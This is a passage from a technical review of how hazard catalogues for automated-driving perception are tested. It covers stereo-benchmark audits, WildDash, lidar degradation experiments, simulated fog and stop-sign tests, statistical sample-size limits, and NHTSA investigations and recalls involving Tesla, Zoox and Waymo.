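The experiment used three collections of stereo images, two editions of the Middlebury benchmark, which shows indoor scenes, and KITTI, which shows street scenes. Experts searched the images for the 289 conditions on the stereo list and outlined the area each one affected. If a condition occurred in a collection, they had to mark it there at least once. Six stereo programs then calculated how far each pixel shifts between the left and right images. A pixel counted as wrong if the calculated shift was off by more than two pixels or missing.

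The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest values, among the six programs, of the error rate inside the outlines divided by the rate over the whole image. *Ground truth* means the correct distances the team used to score the programs.

| Collection | Image pairs | Listed conditions found | Pixels with ground truth, whole image | Pixels with ground truth, inside outlines | Error ratio |
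|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 95.9% | 92.5% | 1.15–1.95 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 96.9% | 91.2% | 1.47–1.97 |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 1.05–2.23 |

Every program did worse inside the outlines than overall, in all three collections. To check whether this was only because the patches were small, the team also placed boxes of the same size at random. The error in these boxes was close to that of the whole image, so the difficulty comes from the places the experts chose rather than from patch size. Boxes centred on the marked areas had nearly as much error as the exact outlines, so a rough box is enough to mark a difficult area.

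These controls do not rule out that experts in stereo vision, who know what a difficult image looks like, would have circled the same blank walls and shiny surfaces without any list. As in the derivation of the entries, no second group worked without the list for comparison.

KITTI gives the weakest evidence of the three collections, although it is the only one recorded on roads. Its ground truth comes from a laser scanner, which, like the stereo programs, has trouble with reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. As a result, more than 60 per cent of the pixels inside the outlines have no ground-truth distance and are not scored. If a program erred on 10 per cent of the scored pixels and 60 per cent of the others, its measured error would be 10 per cent, but its true error would be about 41 per cent. The KITTI ratios also vary widely, and the program with the highest ratio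 on Middlebury 2014 (1.97) has the lowest on KITTI (1.05).

The ratios are also averages over many conditions. The experts drew 101 outlines for the 76 conditions in KITTI, so at least 51 conditions had only one outline. The experiment supports the list as a whole, but it cannot identify entries that do no harm.

### Using the list to audit test data

In the same search, Middlebury 2006 covered 12 per cent of the list, Middlebury 2014 covered 20 per cent and KITTI covered 26 per cent. Even if no condition appeared in more than one collection, the three together would contain only 167 of the 289 conditions, so at least 122 appeared in none of them. The missing conditions included many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor. Most of the conditions that appeared involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or occlusion.

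KITTI did best partly because its recordings contain motion blur and windscreen reflections, which are defects in ordinary photography but useful for this purpose. An audit of this kind is still lenient, because it counts a condition as covered if a single image shows it. A program could fail on that image and succeed on the next hundred like it, or the reverse.

The audit also depends on how people read the entries. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) reported that analysts could interpret the same generic entry considerably differently. To prevent this, they agreed on one precise description of what an image must show before anyone started searching. They also required correct distances at the affected place and an affected area large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image.

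That size rule makes the results more stable but can exclude important cases. In a 640 by 480 pixel image, 1/64 of the area is 4,800 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 50 metres away is about 35 pixels tall and perhaps 12 wide, or 420 pixels in area. A car at town speeds should be able to detect her at that distance, but an auditor who followed the example strictly would not count an image in which glare hid only her.

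The team surveyed 28 stereo datasets, audited five of them and ran nine stereo programs on the images. Frames with listed conditions tended to be difficult. The team also found that a few challenging frames were enough to compare programs meaningfully, which matters to anyone paying for correct labels.

### WildDash

A team can also collect new images to fit the list instead of auditing existing ones. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues did this in *WildDash* for *semantic segmentation*, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or sky. They took frames from dashcam videos recorded around the world, narrowed them to about 1,800 candidates, and selected 141 road scenes for a test set whose correct answers they kept secret.

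The researchers wanted a separate result for each entry, but they had too few suitable images. The cause of a problem was also often unclear, since blur, for example, can come from motion or poor focus. So they merged the entries into ten groups, including blur, particles in the air, overexposure and a dirty or reflecting windscreen. They rated each group as absent, slight or severe in every image.

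Another 15 images show things the network should reject as input, such as an aquarium, an upside-down street and a road scene built from toys. Ordinary test sets rarely include such images. A network that labels an aquarium as road with high confidence may also label images from a failed camera with high confidence.

The WildDash website calculates the effect of a condition as

impact = min(S_slight, S_severe) / max(S_absent, S_slight) − 1

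where S is the network's score on each group of images. For three networks in its results table, trouble on the windscreen lowered the score by 33 to 39 per cent and particles by 22 to 42 per cent. Overexposure cost 7 to 15 per cent. A developer could reasonably start with a better wiper.

Small effects in this table call for caution because the formula can never give a positive result. S_slight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed 1. Suppose a network scores 40 without the condition, 50 when it is slight and 40 when it is severe. The network does equally well on clean and severely affected images, yet the formula gives an impact of −20 per cent. In the original test set, the three groups for a condition average 47 images each, and differences between streets could easily produce such a pattern. A loss of 7 per cent may therefore be due to chance,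 while losses above 30 per cent in all three networks are harder to attribute to it.

The dataset's second version also supports the idea that such lists can guide training. Zendel (2022) reports in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* that adding this version's images to the training data improved results in visually difficult scenes. The paper also introduced classifiers that automatically find images with a given condition, so people no longer have to search every frame.

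### Moments when camera and lidar both degrade

Zendel and colleagues used these classifiers to test the list that links camera and lidar entries. They ran three of the classifiers on about 41,000 frames from A2D2, a collection of camera and lidar recordings published by Audi. The classifiers selected 3,455 frames with overexposure, airborne particles or underexposure. People then inspected the lidar points for each frame.

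| Condition in the camera image | Frames selected | False alarms | Lidar unaffected | Lidar slightly degraded | Lidar severely degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Airborne particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Lidar was severely degraded in 28 per cent of the frames with particles, but in only 0.15 per cent of those with overexposure. Much of the degradation from particles was due to spray from cars on wet motorways, where lidar points were missing for the road and other vehicles as well as for the water. These recordings therefore give some support for adding lidar to cope with glare, but much less for adding it to cope with spray.

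However, the overexposure figure does not rule out low sun as a threat. Many of those frames showed a bright sky without the sun in view, and a lidar has nothing to measure in the sky. The underexposure figure covers only dark objects in daylight, because A2D2 contains no night scenes. Some static black signs left gaps in the lidar data.

The percentages also don't describe lidar performance in general, because a camera classifier selected the frames. The sample would have excluded any moment when the lidar was degraded but the camera image looked fine. Audi had cleaned the point clouds before publishing them, which may have hidden some faults.

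In the laboratory, the team could change one thing at a time. They placed objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive lidar in a dark room and compared the results with those for an ordinary flat surface. The table shows some of the results.

| Test object | Points compared with ordinary surface | Points in the wrong place | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro-reflectors, seen head-on | 10% | 12% | 0.3 cm |
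| Glass carafe | 23% | 99% | 170 cm |
| Empty acrylic stand | 5% | 100% | 185 cm |
| Same stand holding a sheet of paper | 100% | 0% | 0.1 cm |
| Very black paint, seen head-on | 100% | 91% | 2.2 cm |
| Black spray paint, seen at 45 degrees | 100% | 53% | 0.5 cm |
| Infrared lamps shining on a surface | 100% | 0% | 0 cm |
| Infrared lamps pointing at the lidar | 57% | 47% | 0.5 cm |

The lidar measured the wall behind the glass carafe, as the entry on transparent objects predicts. The entry on dark objects predicts that they return no signal, but the black paint returned as many points as the ordinary surface, shifted by 2 centimetres. The entry may still hold at longer range, because the signal from a surface that fills the beam falls with the square of the distance and would be 400 times weaker at 50 metres than at 2.5 metres. The experiment shows that an entry for dark objects needs to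 specify a distance.

The lamps delivered more than four times the lidar's own power at its wavelength, yet lighting the surface with them had no visible effect. Gaps appeared only when the lamps pointed straight at the sensor. A catalogue entry labelled only "bright light" would therefore combine a harmless case with a harmful one. The sensor's manual gave a minimum distance of 1 metre, but the team saw faults at up to 2.2 metres.

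### Altered stop signs in fog

The stereo programs of 2015 differ greatly from the networks in current cars, and all these experiments mostly test one condition at a time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of combined conditions on five object-detection networks. The team, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour in CARLA.

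The researchers varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction, with three settings for each, and combined these with four degrees of occlusion to give 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstacles, including signs with altered colour, contrast and texture. The researchers averaged the five networks' confidence that a stop sign was present and required this average to be at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road.

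Fog and the sun's height had the largest effects among the weather settings. The table shows five of the cases the team describes in detail.

| Stop sign | Weather | Sun above horizon | Confidence at stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Clear | 23° | About 0 |
| Partly hidden by a tree | Full cloud, heavy rain, 57% fog | 10° | 0.70 |
| Altered | Clear | 75° | 0.40 |
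| Altered | Clear, described as glare | −10° | 0.40 |
| Altered | 71% fog | 10° | 0.02 |

Showing that fog and an altered sign are worse together than either is alone requires four measurements: an ordinary sign and an altered sign, each in clear weather and in fog. The published cases do not include an unobstructed ordinary sign in the same dense fog. If the network's confidence in that sign was also 0.02, the alteration made no difference in that fog.

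The evidence on glare is even weaker. The sun was set at −10 degrees, which is below the horizon, and Vassilev and colleagues elsewhere call the same setting night. The test therefore does not represent low sun shining into a windscreen, and the equal values of 0.40 do not show that glare is harmless to a car's perception of an altered sign.

Comparing conditions at a single distance can also mislead. With the altered sign in clear weather, confidence fell from about 0.65 at 35 metres to 0.15 at 32 metres, rose to 0.70 at 23 metres and fell again to 0.42 at 17 metres. A comparison made a few metres earlier would have made fog look much less important.

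The rain experiments used the stopping distance for dry asphalt. The team calculated that a car travelling at 30 miles an hour, with a reaction time of one second, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A network that first recognises the sign at 30 metres in the rain would therefore pass, although the car could not stop in time.

Two drives with a real car gave similarly surprising results without bad weather. In both, a person partly blocked the stop sign. At 10 miles an hour, confidence was high from 28 metres, fell to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at 7. At 25 miles an hour, it stayed at zero until the car was closer to the sign than its stopping distance of 19 metres. All five networks missed the sign, so a monitor that checks for disagreement between them would have raised no alarm.

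### Tolerance that depends on the driving scene

The effect of a condition may also depend on what the car is doing. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this on Alpamayo R1, a driving model with downloadable weights that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. They altered each of 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways: four strengths of random pixel noise, two of artificial fog, one darkening and one brightening.

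The two researchers called a noise strength safe if the average path error stayed within 15 per cent of the error on clean images. Over all clips, the limit was 50. Six types of scene had at least 30 clips. In four of them (passing, turning right, stop signals and junctions), the model stayed within the 15 per cent margin even at 70, the strongest noise tested. The limit was 50 for the other two, lane keeping and following another vehicle. The researchers suggest that a traffic light remains visible through heavy noise, while judging the distance to the car ahead needs finer detail.

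The differences between scenes are uncertain. When the researchers resampled their clips 10,000 times, stop signals had a limit of 70 in only 56 per cent of the samples. The 95 per cent interval for lane keeping ran from 10 to 70, which includes every limit they found. The percentage rule also favours scenes with a larger clean error, because it gives them a larger allowance: 37 centimetres for stop signals, which had a clean error of 2.47 metres, compared with 20 centimetres for lane keeping, which had a clean error of 1.31 metres.

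The evidence on the severity of errors is stronger. When a disturbance changed the model's explanation, the path usually changed much more than when the explanation stayed the same. The researchers sorted the cases with a changed explanation into six bands by the size of the change in path. At stop signals, 11.8 per cent of these cases fell into the two worst bands, compared with 2.9 per cent for lane keeping. As a share of all disturbed runs, whether or not the explanation changed, the figures are about 2.9 per cent for stop signals and 0.8 per cent for lane keeping. Stop signals had the higher noise limit, so a catalogue that recorded only that limit would make them look safer than lane keeping.

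Such detail is rare in *corruption benchmarks*, which apply a fixed set of disturbances to many images and compare models. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe two recent ones for models that process both images and text. RoboDriveVLM, from December 2025, includes six kinds of sensor disturbance, five kinds of disturbed instruction and 64,559 planned paths. DriveBench, from January 2025, tested 12 models under 17 input conditions. Both report overall losses rather than results by driving scene.

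DriveBench also showed that when image quality was poor, models relied on what the text led them to expect. If a question mentions a junction, "slow down" is a plausible answer even from a model given no image. A small drop in performance under fog can therefore mean either that the model handles fog well or that it was hardly using the image. Testing the model on a black image would help distinguish the two.

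### From clear weather to rain

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a detector that finds cars in lidar data and meets its target in clear weather also meets it in rain. They combined four networks and used two measures of uncertainty, one based on how much the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differ, the other on the networks' confidence that the car exists. The detector rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold, and the target limits the average share of false detections among those that remain.

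Patel and Jung chose thresholds under one condition and applied them unchanged under another, such as far objects instead of near ones or rain instead of clear weather. When the limit on false detections was 1 per cent, some thresholds failed after the distance changed. Thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain only at looser limits. At 10 per cent, they let through too many false detections for at least one of the two measures.

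A common summary score would not have shown this failure. It measures how well uncertainty separates correct detections from false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For one of the uncertainty measures, the score rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856. But false detections also rose from 33 to 42 per cent of all detections, so an equally good filter would let more of them through. They were also spread differently over the frames.

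Meeting the target can also be misleading, because a detector that rejects everything reports no false objects. The thresholds that still met the 1 per cent limit after a change of condition kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections, so a car using any of them would ignore more than two thirds of the vehicles its networks had correctly found. The test therefore needs a second target for missed objects.

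All these results treat every frame as independent evidence, which Patel and Jung say is wrong because frames recorded half a second apart show the same cars on the same road. When they counted whole recordings instead, there was enough data for a verdict in only 5 of 240 comparisons, and none showed a failure.

The amount required follows from a short calculation. Suppose false detections make up slightly more than a share α, and each recording either contains only false detections or none. The chance that n independent recordings all look clean is then about (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep the chance of such a lucky result below δ, a team needs

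n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, choosing a threshold takes 299 recordings. Testing it at the stricter δ of 2.5 per cent takes another 368. Any false detection raises these numbers. The validation data had 24 daytime scenes with rain. Even a single test at δ = 5 per cent that used all 24 and found no false detections could only rule out a share above about 12 per cent.

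The rain scenes also came from different places and had different traffic from the clear ones, so rain may not have caused the whole difference. For many catalogue entries, the result of such a test will be "not determined". Entries need a separate place to record this, because readers may otherwise assume that an untested condition is harmless.

### Pairs, triples and covering arrays

The 289 conditions on the stereo list form 289 × 288 / 2 = 41,616 pairs and about 3.98 million triples. If each condition or pair required 667 recordings (299 + 368), a team would need about 193,000 recordings for the single conditions and 28 million for the pairs. At 20 seconds each, the recordings of pairs would last more than 17 years. Many pairs are impossible or obviously irrelevant, but removing nine tenths of them would still leave more than a year and a half of continuous recording.

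Software testers use *covering arrays* to reduce the number of tests. In a pairwise covering array, every pair of settings appears together in at least one test, and each test covers many pairs at once. Three conditions that are either present or absent have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair.

| Test | Low sun | Wet road | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
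| 2 | Absent | Present | Present |
| 3 | Present | Absent | Present |
| 4 | Present | Present | Absent |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of "absent" and "present". In the stop-sign study, 18 of the 972 scenarios would cover every pair of settings. Vassilev and colleagues instead tested every combination, and they regret that this left no room for more conditions or finer steps. They suggest random sampling, or a search that concentrates on settings where the networks already perform poorly.

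The small table also shows what a covering array leaves out. No test combines low sun, a wet road and an altered sign, so a network that fails only when all three occur would pass every test. An array that covers triples would include this case but could miss combinations of four. The tests also cover only the chosen settings. If the only settings for fog are absent and dense, the tests don't show how the network performs in light fog, or when a fog bank begins just before a junction.

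Covering arrays suit software options better than threats on a road. In theory, 12 tests can cover every pair of 289 conditions that are each present or absent, but on average each test would contain about half the conditions, or more than 140. No camera will record such a scene, and a failure would not show which condition caused it.

One harmful condition can also hide the effect of another. The ambulance in the stop-sign study cut confidence to almost zero in clear weather, so adding fog could hardly lower it further at that distance. A tester who looked only at scenes with the ambulance might decide that fog doesn't matter.

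Each test therefore has to contain few conditions, so more tests are needed. A scene with five conditions covers ten pairs, so covering all 41,616 pairs takes at least 4,162 scenes. That is feasible in a simulator with one scene per group of conditions, though still far from the hundreds of recordings per condition that the rain calculation requires. These scenes can find pairs that deserve closer study, but a single success is very little evidence that a pair is safe.

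### What simulated weather can show

Most tests of combinations have to use artificial weather, because researchers can't arrange for fog and low sun to occur together. Simulation also lets them change only the fog while keeping the road, the sign and the pedestrian the same, so any change in the output comes from the fog. Recorded data rarely allow such an exact comparison, as the rain scenes show.

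The fog, however, is simulated. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, that its weather is especially simplified, and that its images stay sharp at speeds where a real camera's would blur. The networks were trained on ordinary photographs, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar look of the simulator. They recognised the ordinary sign in clear weather well before the stopping distance, which is some evidence against this, but that result cannot show whether simulated fog affects recognition as much as real fog does.

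Their drives with a real car do not check the size of the fog effect either, because they included a person in front of a sign but no bad weather. The drives do support the finding that confidence can collapse suddenly when something hides part of the sign.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed real images, which keeps the streets realistic but simplifies the disturbance. They changed all camera views at the same time, but on a real car a drop of water may cover only one lens. That could be easier or harder for the network, depending on where the pedestrian is. Their artificial fog also left the recorded driving unchanged, although a driver in real fog would probably have slowed down.

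A failure in simulated weather is therefore a good reason to look for the same failure on a road. Success in simulation is much weaker evidence about performance on the road, particularly for conditions the simulator renders crudely. A catalogue should not present the size of a loss measured in simulation as the loss to expect in real weather.

A carmaker could check its simulator by recording the same junction in clear weather and in real fog, adding artificial fog to the clear recording, and comparing where the network makes mistakes. If the network misses the same pedestrians in both versions, the artificial fog is a reasonable substitute for real fog when testing that network at that fog density. The carmaker would have to repeat the check after retraining, because a network trained on thousands of artificially fogged images may have learned to recognise the artificial fog.

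## Entries found in recorded driving and vehicles in use

Experiments with fog, noise or altered signs test conditions that somebody has already thought of. Recorded driving can also reveal conditions nobody has listed, because it contains the network's mistakes whether or not anyone expected them. An engineer can examine an unexplained mistake and ask what was unusual about the scene. But a fleet records far more scenes than people can inspect, so somebody has to choose which ones to look at.

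### Using known conditions to find unknown ones

Adee and colleagues at Bosch write down what they already know about a sensor's weaknesses and inspect only the scenes that this knowledge explains poorly. They tried the method on a car with four lidars on the corners of its roof, driven mostly on European motorways. A neural network detected the surrounding vehicles.

Two experts first drew a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Theirs had seven variables. Weather affects the road surface and the light, and both affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (a vehicle only partly in view) affect whether the detector misses a vehicle.

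The team filled in the tables by counting cases in 80 per cent of the data, chosen at random:

P(missed | conditions) = missed vehicles under these conditions / all vehicles under these conditions

They used the other 20 per cent to look for surprises, such as a missed car that was in full view rather than behind a lorry. The *p-value* of an outcome is the share of outcomes in the first part of the data that were at least as improbable. Many vehicles have exactly the same probability, so the p-value is a range.

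Suppose the first part contains 9,999 vehicles. The detector missed 599 that were in full view, and another 100 had even less probable outcomes. The p-value of a newly missed car in full view then ranges from 1 per cent (100/10,000) to 7 per cent (700/10,000). The team's limit of 5 per cent lies two thirds of the way along this range, so the car counts as two thirds of a surprise.

The method flags a scene if its surprises add up to more than 5 per cent of its vehicles. The limit is 0.4 in a scene with eight vehicles, so this one missed car is enough, but a scene with 20 vehicles would need two. The rule also flags surprising successes, such as a car that the detector found although it was almost completely hidden.

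The method flagged an average of 3.7 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. The team ran separate tests for missed detections, occlusion and reflection. The experts examined the random split with the most flagged scenes.

| Test | Flagged scenes | Experts suggested a new condition | Experts found no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | 62 | 33 | 29 |
| Occlusion | 121 | 65 | 56 |
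| Reflection | 23 | 13 | 10 |

For missed detections, the experts named traffic density and vehicle size 20 times each. Rarer suggestions included cars loaded on a trailer (five times), a neighbouring lane at a different height (three) and roadworks (two). They also found eight labelling errors, which are mistakes in the reference data and pose no threat to a car. The suggestions add up to 90 for 33 scenes, so a typical scene had two or three possible explanations, and the experts could not tell which was right by looking at it.

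In the last step, the team tests each suggested condition by adding it to the diagram, learning the probabilities again and checking whether the method now flags fewer scenes. Adding traffic density cut the number of flagged scenes by 25 per cent for missed detections and by 50 per cent for occlusion, and the experts accepted it. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving raised the number by 29 per cent, and they rejected it. Whether to distinguish city from motorway remained undecided because fewer than 900 of about 200,000 data points came from cities.

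Cars on trailers, roadworks and lanes at different heights were not tested because the data had no labels for them, so the more unusual suggestions remained conjectures. The experts accepted only one condition, traffic density, which was missing from their diagram. Engineers already knew about it, since Adee and colleagues mention it in their introduction as a known influence on lidar. The trial is therefore better evidence that the method finds gaps in one team's model than that it finds conditions unknown to everyone.

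The method assumes that scenes of the rare kind appear only in the second part of the data, which is unlikely if the data are split randomly. If cars on trailers appear in both parts, the misses they cause raise the probabilities that the method learns, so later misses of the same kind look less surprising. As a result, the more common an unlisted threat is, the harder it can be for the method to detect.

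A drop in flagged scenes doesn't prove a cause. Adee and colleagues point out that a third, missing variable could explain the effect of traffic density. The flagging rule could also contribute, because its limit depends on how many vehicles are in the scene. The method can find a missed vehicle only if somebody has labelled it.

### Reconstructing the moments when a driver took over

Another way to select scenes is to use *disengagements*, which an automated car records when it does something wrong and the safety driver takes control. Volkswagen ran a fleet of prototypes in Hamburg from 2019, and Zhu built software that turns the fleet's disengagements into simulator scenes. She intended these scenes to compensate for the personal biases of experts in workshops like the ones she had organised.

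In one case, a car turning left at a junction correctly detected a cyclist crossing the road it was entering but did not slow down, so the driver took over. The car's ten-second log of the event contained 163 objects, of which three mattered: this cyclist, a second cyclist, and the vehicle behind, which could have hit the car if the car had braked.

The software works from the car's log of detected objects, which contains the perception network's own errors. It corrects the log in three stages:

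1. It gives each object one fixed size and class. The log may show the same van growing, shrinking and turning into a lorry, so the software relies on the moments when the car had the best view, judged by distance, angle and occlusion.
2. It removes objects that do not affect the car's manoeuvre. It keeps those in relevant lanes that are close enough to matter at their speed, and always keeps the vehicle directly behind.
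3. It deletes phantom objects and repairs gaps. A phantom may exist for only a moment, change speed implausibly or pass through other objects. If a real object appears late or vanishes early, the software extends its path along the lane. If an object vanishes and another appears nearby soon afterwards, it joins the two.

Zhu developed the software on 137 disengagements and checked it on ten others. In these ten, it reduced 1,154 logged objects to 71 and kept all 50 that people had marked as relevant. It removed all 22 phantoms without deleting a real object. The check barely tested gap repair, because only one object in the ten scenes needed it.

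The software cannot restore an object that the car never detected, so a pedestrian in dark clothing whom the car missed throughout is also missing from the reconstructed scene. A simulated car can drive through the spot where she stood without hitting anyone. The reconstruction also leaves out glare, fog and wet asphalt, because the log lists only objects. A person can search for these threats in the video that the fleet also recorded.

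Zhu suggests using the corrected scene for diagnosis. If the simulated car repeats the dangerous manoeuvre, engineers should examine its planning software. If it drives safely, the corrected errors may have been the cause, and engineers should compare the original log with the corrected one. This comparison would not reveal the pedestrian in dark clothing, because she is in neither version. Zhu could not try the diagnosis because the software that drove the cars was no longer available.

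Some disengagements have nothing to do with the surroundings, such as when a computer crashes or a nervous driver intervenes too early. Somebody has to filter these out first, and even developers with full access to the system have to find the cause of each remaining case by hand. The software provides scenes worth investigating, but they can become catalogue entries only after this work.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

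Customers' vehicles drive much further than any test fleet, and regulators investigate some of their crashes. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise, and it relies on cameras alone.

Two NHTSA summaries dated 18 March 2026, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, respectively close the first phase of an investigation and open the second. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD had not recognised common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not warned the driver until immediately before impact. The agency learned of further crashes in similar surroundings from Tesla's replies, and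 in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The second phase, an engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA is concentrating on the *degradation detection system*, software that should detect when the cameras no longer have a clear enough view and alert the driver. Tesla began work on an update to this system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update.

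In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and why a 2024 update had changed the warning about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way in October, and the defect remains an allegation.

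Published catalogues already listed these conditions. ISO's 2019 document mentions a rising sun in front of a camera, and CV-HAZOP has cells for light that is too strong and for particles in the air. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common". A longer list of threats would therefore not have prevented these crashes.

It would be more useful to add a field to each entry for how the vehicle detects the condition. If this field is empty for "low sun", engineers know that the car may keep driving without a warning. NHTSA asked Tesla for nearly the same information when it requested a description of the visibility conditions that FSD cannot recognise. Tesla cannot compile that list from FSD's own alerts, because FSD gives no alert in conditions it cannot recognise.

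A maker can also deal with a threat by excluding it from the operational design domain, but Tesla's public statements suggest that FSD has no such exclusions. In its letter, NHTSA asks about a post in which Elon Musk, the company's head, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

### Recalls of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no driver to warn, so their makers must either handle every condition in software or keep the vehicles away from it. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox taxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* (2026) reports that nobody had put out cones, and that the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote employee then instructed it to reverse. Nobody was hurt.

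Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles because it may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox called the event the only one of its kind. But Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. The Next Web adds that he told developers to fix the problem by the end of July, and that his complaints included cars that failed to recognise smoke and flares.

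In an earlier recall, documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explains that a car stationary or moving at less than half a metre per second could lose track of a person lying on the ground right beside it and drive off. The company considered this very unlikely at higher speeds.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled 3,791 vehicles after an empty one entered a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Perception worked in this case, unlike in the smoke case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, to avoid faster roads with a high risk of flooding.

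Waymo issued another recall in November 2026, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view.

For each of these four cases, the table gives the closest match among the catalogues described earlier.

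| Case | Closest published entry or cell | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke at a fire | CV-HAZOP: more particles in the medium | Smoke can mark a place that the car should not enter |
| Person lying beside the car | Camera–lidar list: object very close to the sensor | The car had detected the person and then lost track |
| Flooded road | ISO example list: wet road | How deep the water is, and when to stop |
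| Hidden traffic officer | CV-HAZOP: one object completely hides another | An instruction can still apply when nobody can see who gave it |

On this reading, none of the physical conditions was new. But it is easy to match an event to an entry afterwards, particularly when the entry is broad. "More particles" covers fog, dust, snow, smoke and plant seeds, so almost anything in the air would have matched it. A stricter test is whether the entry would have led a team to try a scene with a burning building and no cones around it. A team that read the entry as "dense fog" would have tested whether the car could still detect other vehicles, and might never have tested whether it would stay away from the building.

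The right-hand column mostly covers what a condition means for traffic or what information the car should store, which are questions for an analysis of driving scenes.

### Counting surprises

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has proposed measuring how often a fleet encounters something its developers had not considered. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), he defines a *surprise* as an event that reveals a gap in the requirements or in the developers' knowledge of the surroundings. This differs from an ordinary defect, where the developers knew what the car should do but built it wrongly.

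The idea comes from software testing, where engineers have for decades tracked the number of bugs found per week. If the number falls while the testing stays equally thorough, fewer bugs probably remain. Koopman applies this reasoning to surprises per hour of driving. A rising rate can mean the software has become worse at handling unfamiliar situations, or that the roads have changed, for instance because a new kind of vehicle has appeared.

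Disengagements are a source for this count, but someone has to investigate each one before counting it, because most may not belong. If the developers of the car in Hamburg had required it to give way where it failed to slow down for the cyclist, that failure was an ordinary defect. But a driver who takes over because of a cyclist carrying a mattress may have discovered a surprise.

Koopman also wants developers to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. A team's surprise rate will be misleadingly low if it looks only at collisions, or if tired analysts stop investigating small events halfway through a test programme.

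A fleet might meet 12 surprises in its first 10,000 hours and three in the next 10,000. Even after that improvement, a thousand taxis driving ten hours a day would cover 10,000 hours and meet about three surprises daily. Koopman therefore also asks that vehicles show, before deployment, a good record of recognising that something is wrong and reacting safely. The Zoox taxi, for example, did stop in the smoke, but only after driving into it.

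The recalls show that the surprise rate depends on how a company classifies events. The flooded-road case was an ordinary defect if Waymo had already required its cars to stop for deep water, but a surprise if nobody had specified what they should do on a fast road. Only Waymo's internal documents could settle this. A company that wants a low surprise rate has a reason to call doubtful cases defects, so an outside reviewer would need to see the requirements as they stood before the event.

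The rate also applies to one version of the software in one area, so hours driven before an update are weaker evidence about the new version. Even a stable rate doesn't measure how many kinds of surprise remain or how harmful they are. Estimating the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen takes further mathematics.

### Rare events and unknown mileage

A single event can show that a condition matters, but it gives almost no information about how often it does. The smoke incident came about two months after the recalled Zoox software began running on public roads on 23 April 2026, and the next one might have come a week later or never. Rarer threats may not appear at all before a software update changes the network.

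Reporting rules also affect what regulators learn. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The fatal crash in the Tesla investigation happened on 28 November 2023, and the company reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into late reports from Tesla, some of which had arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

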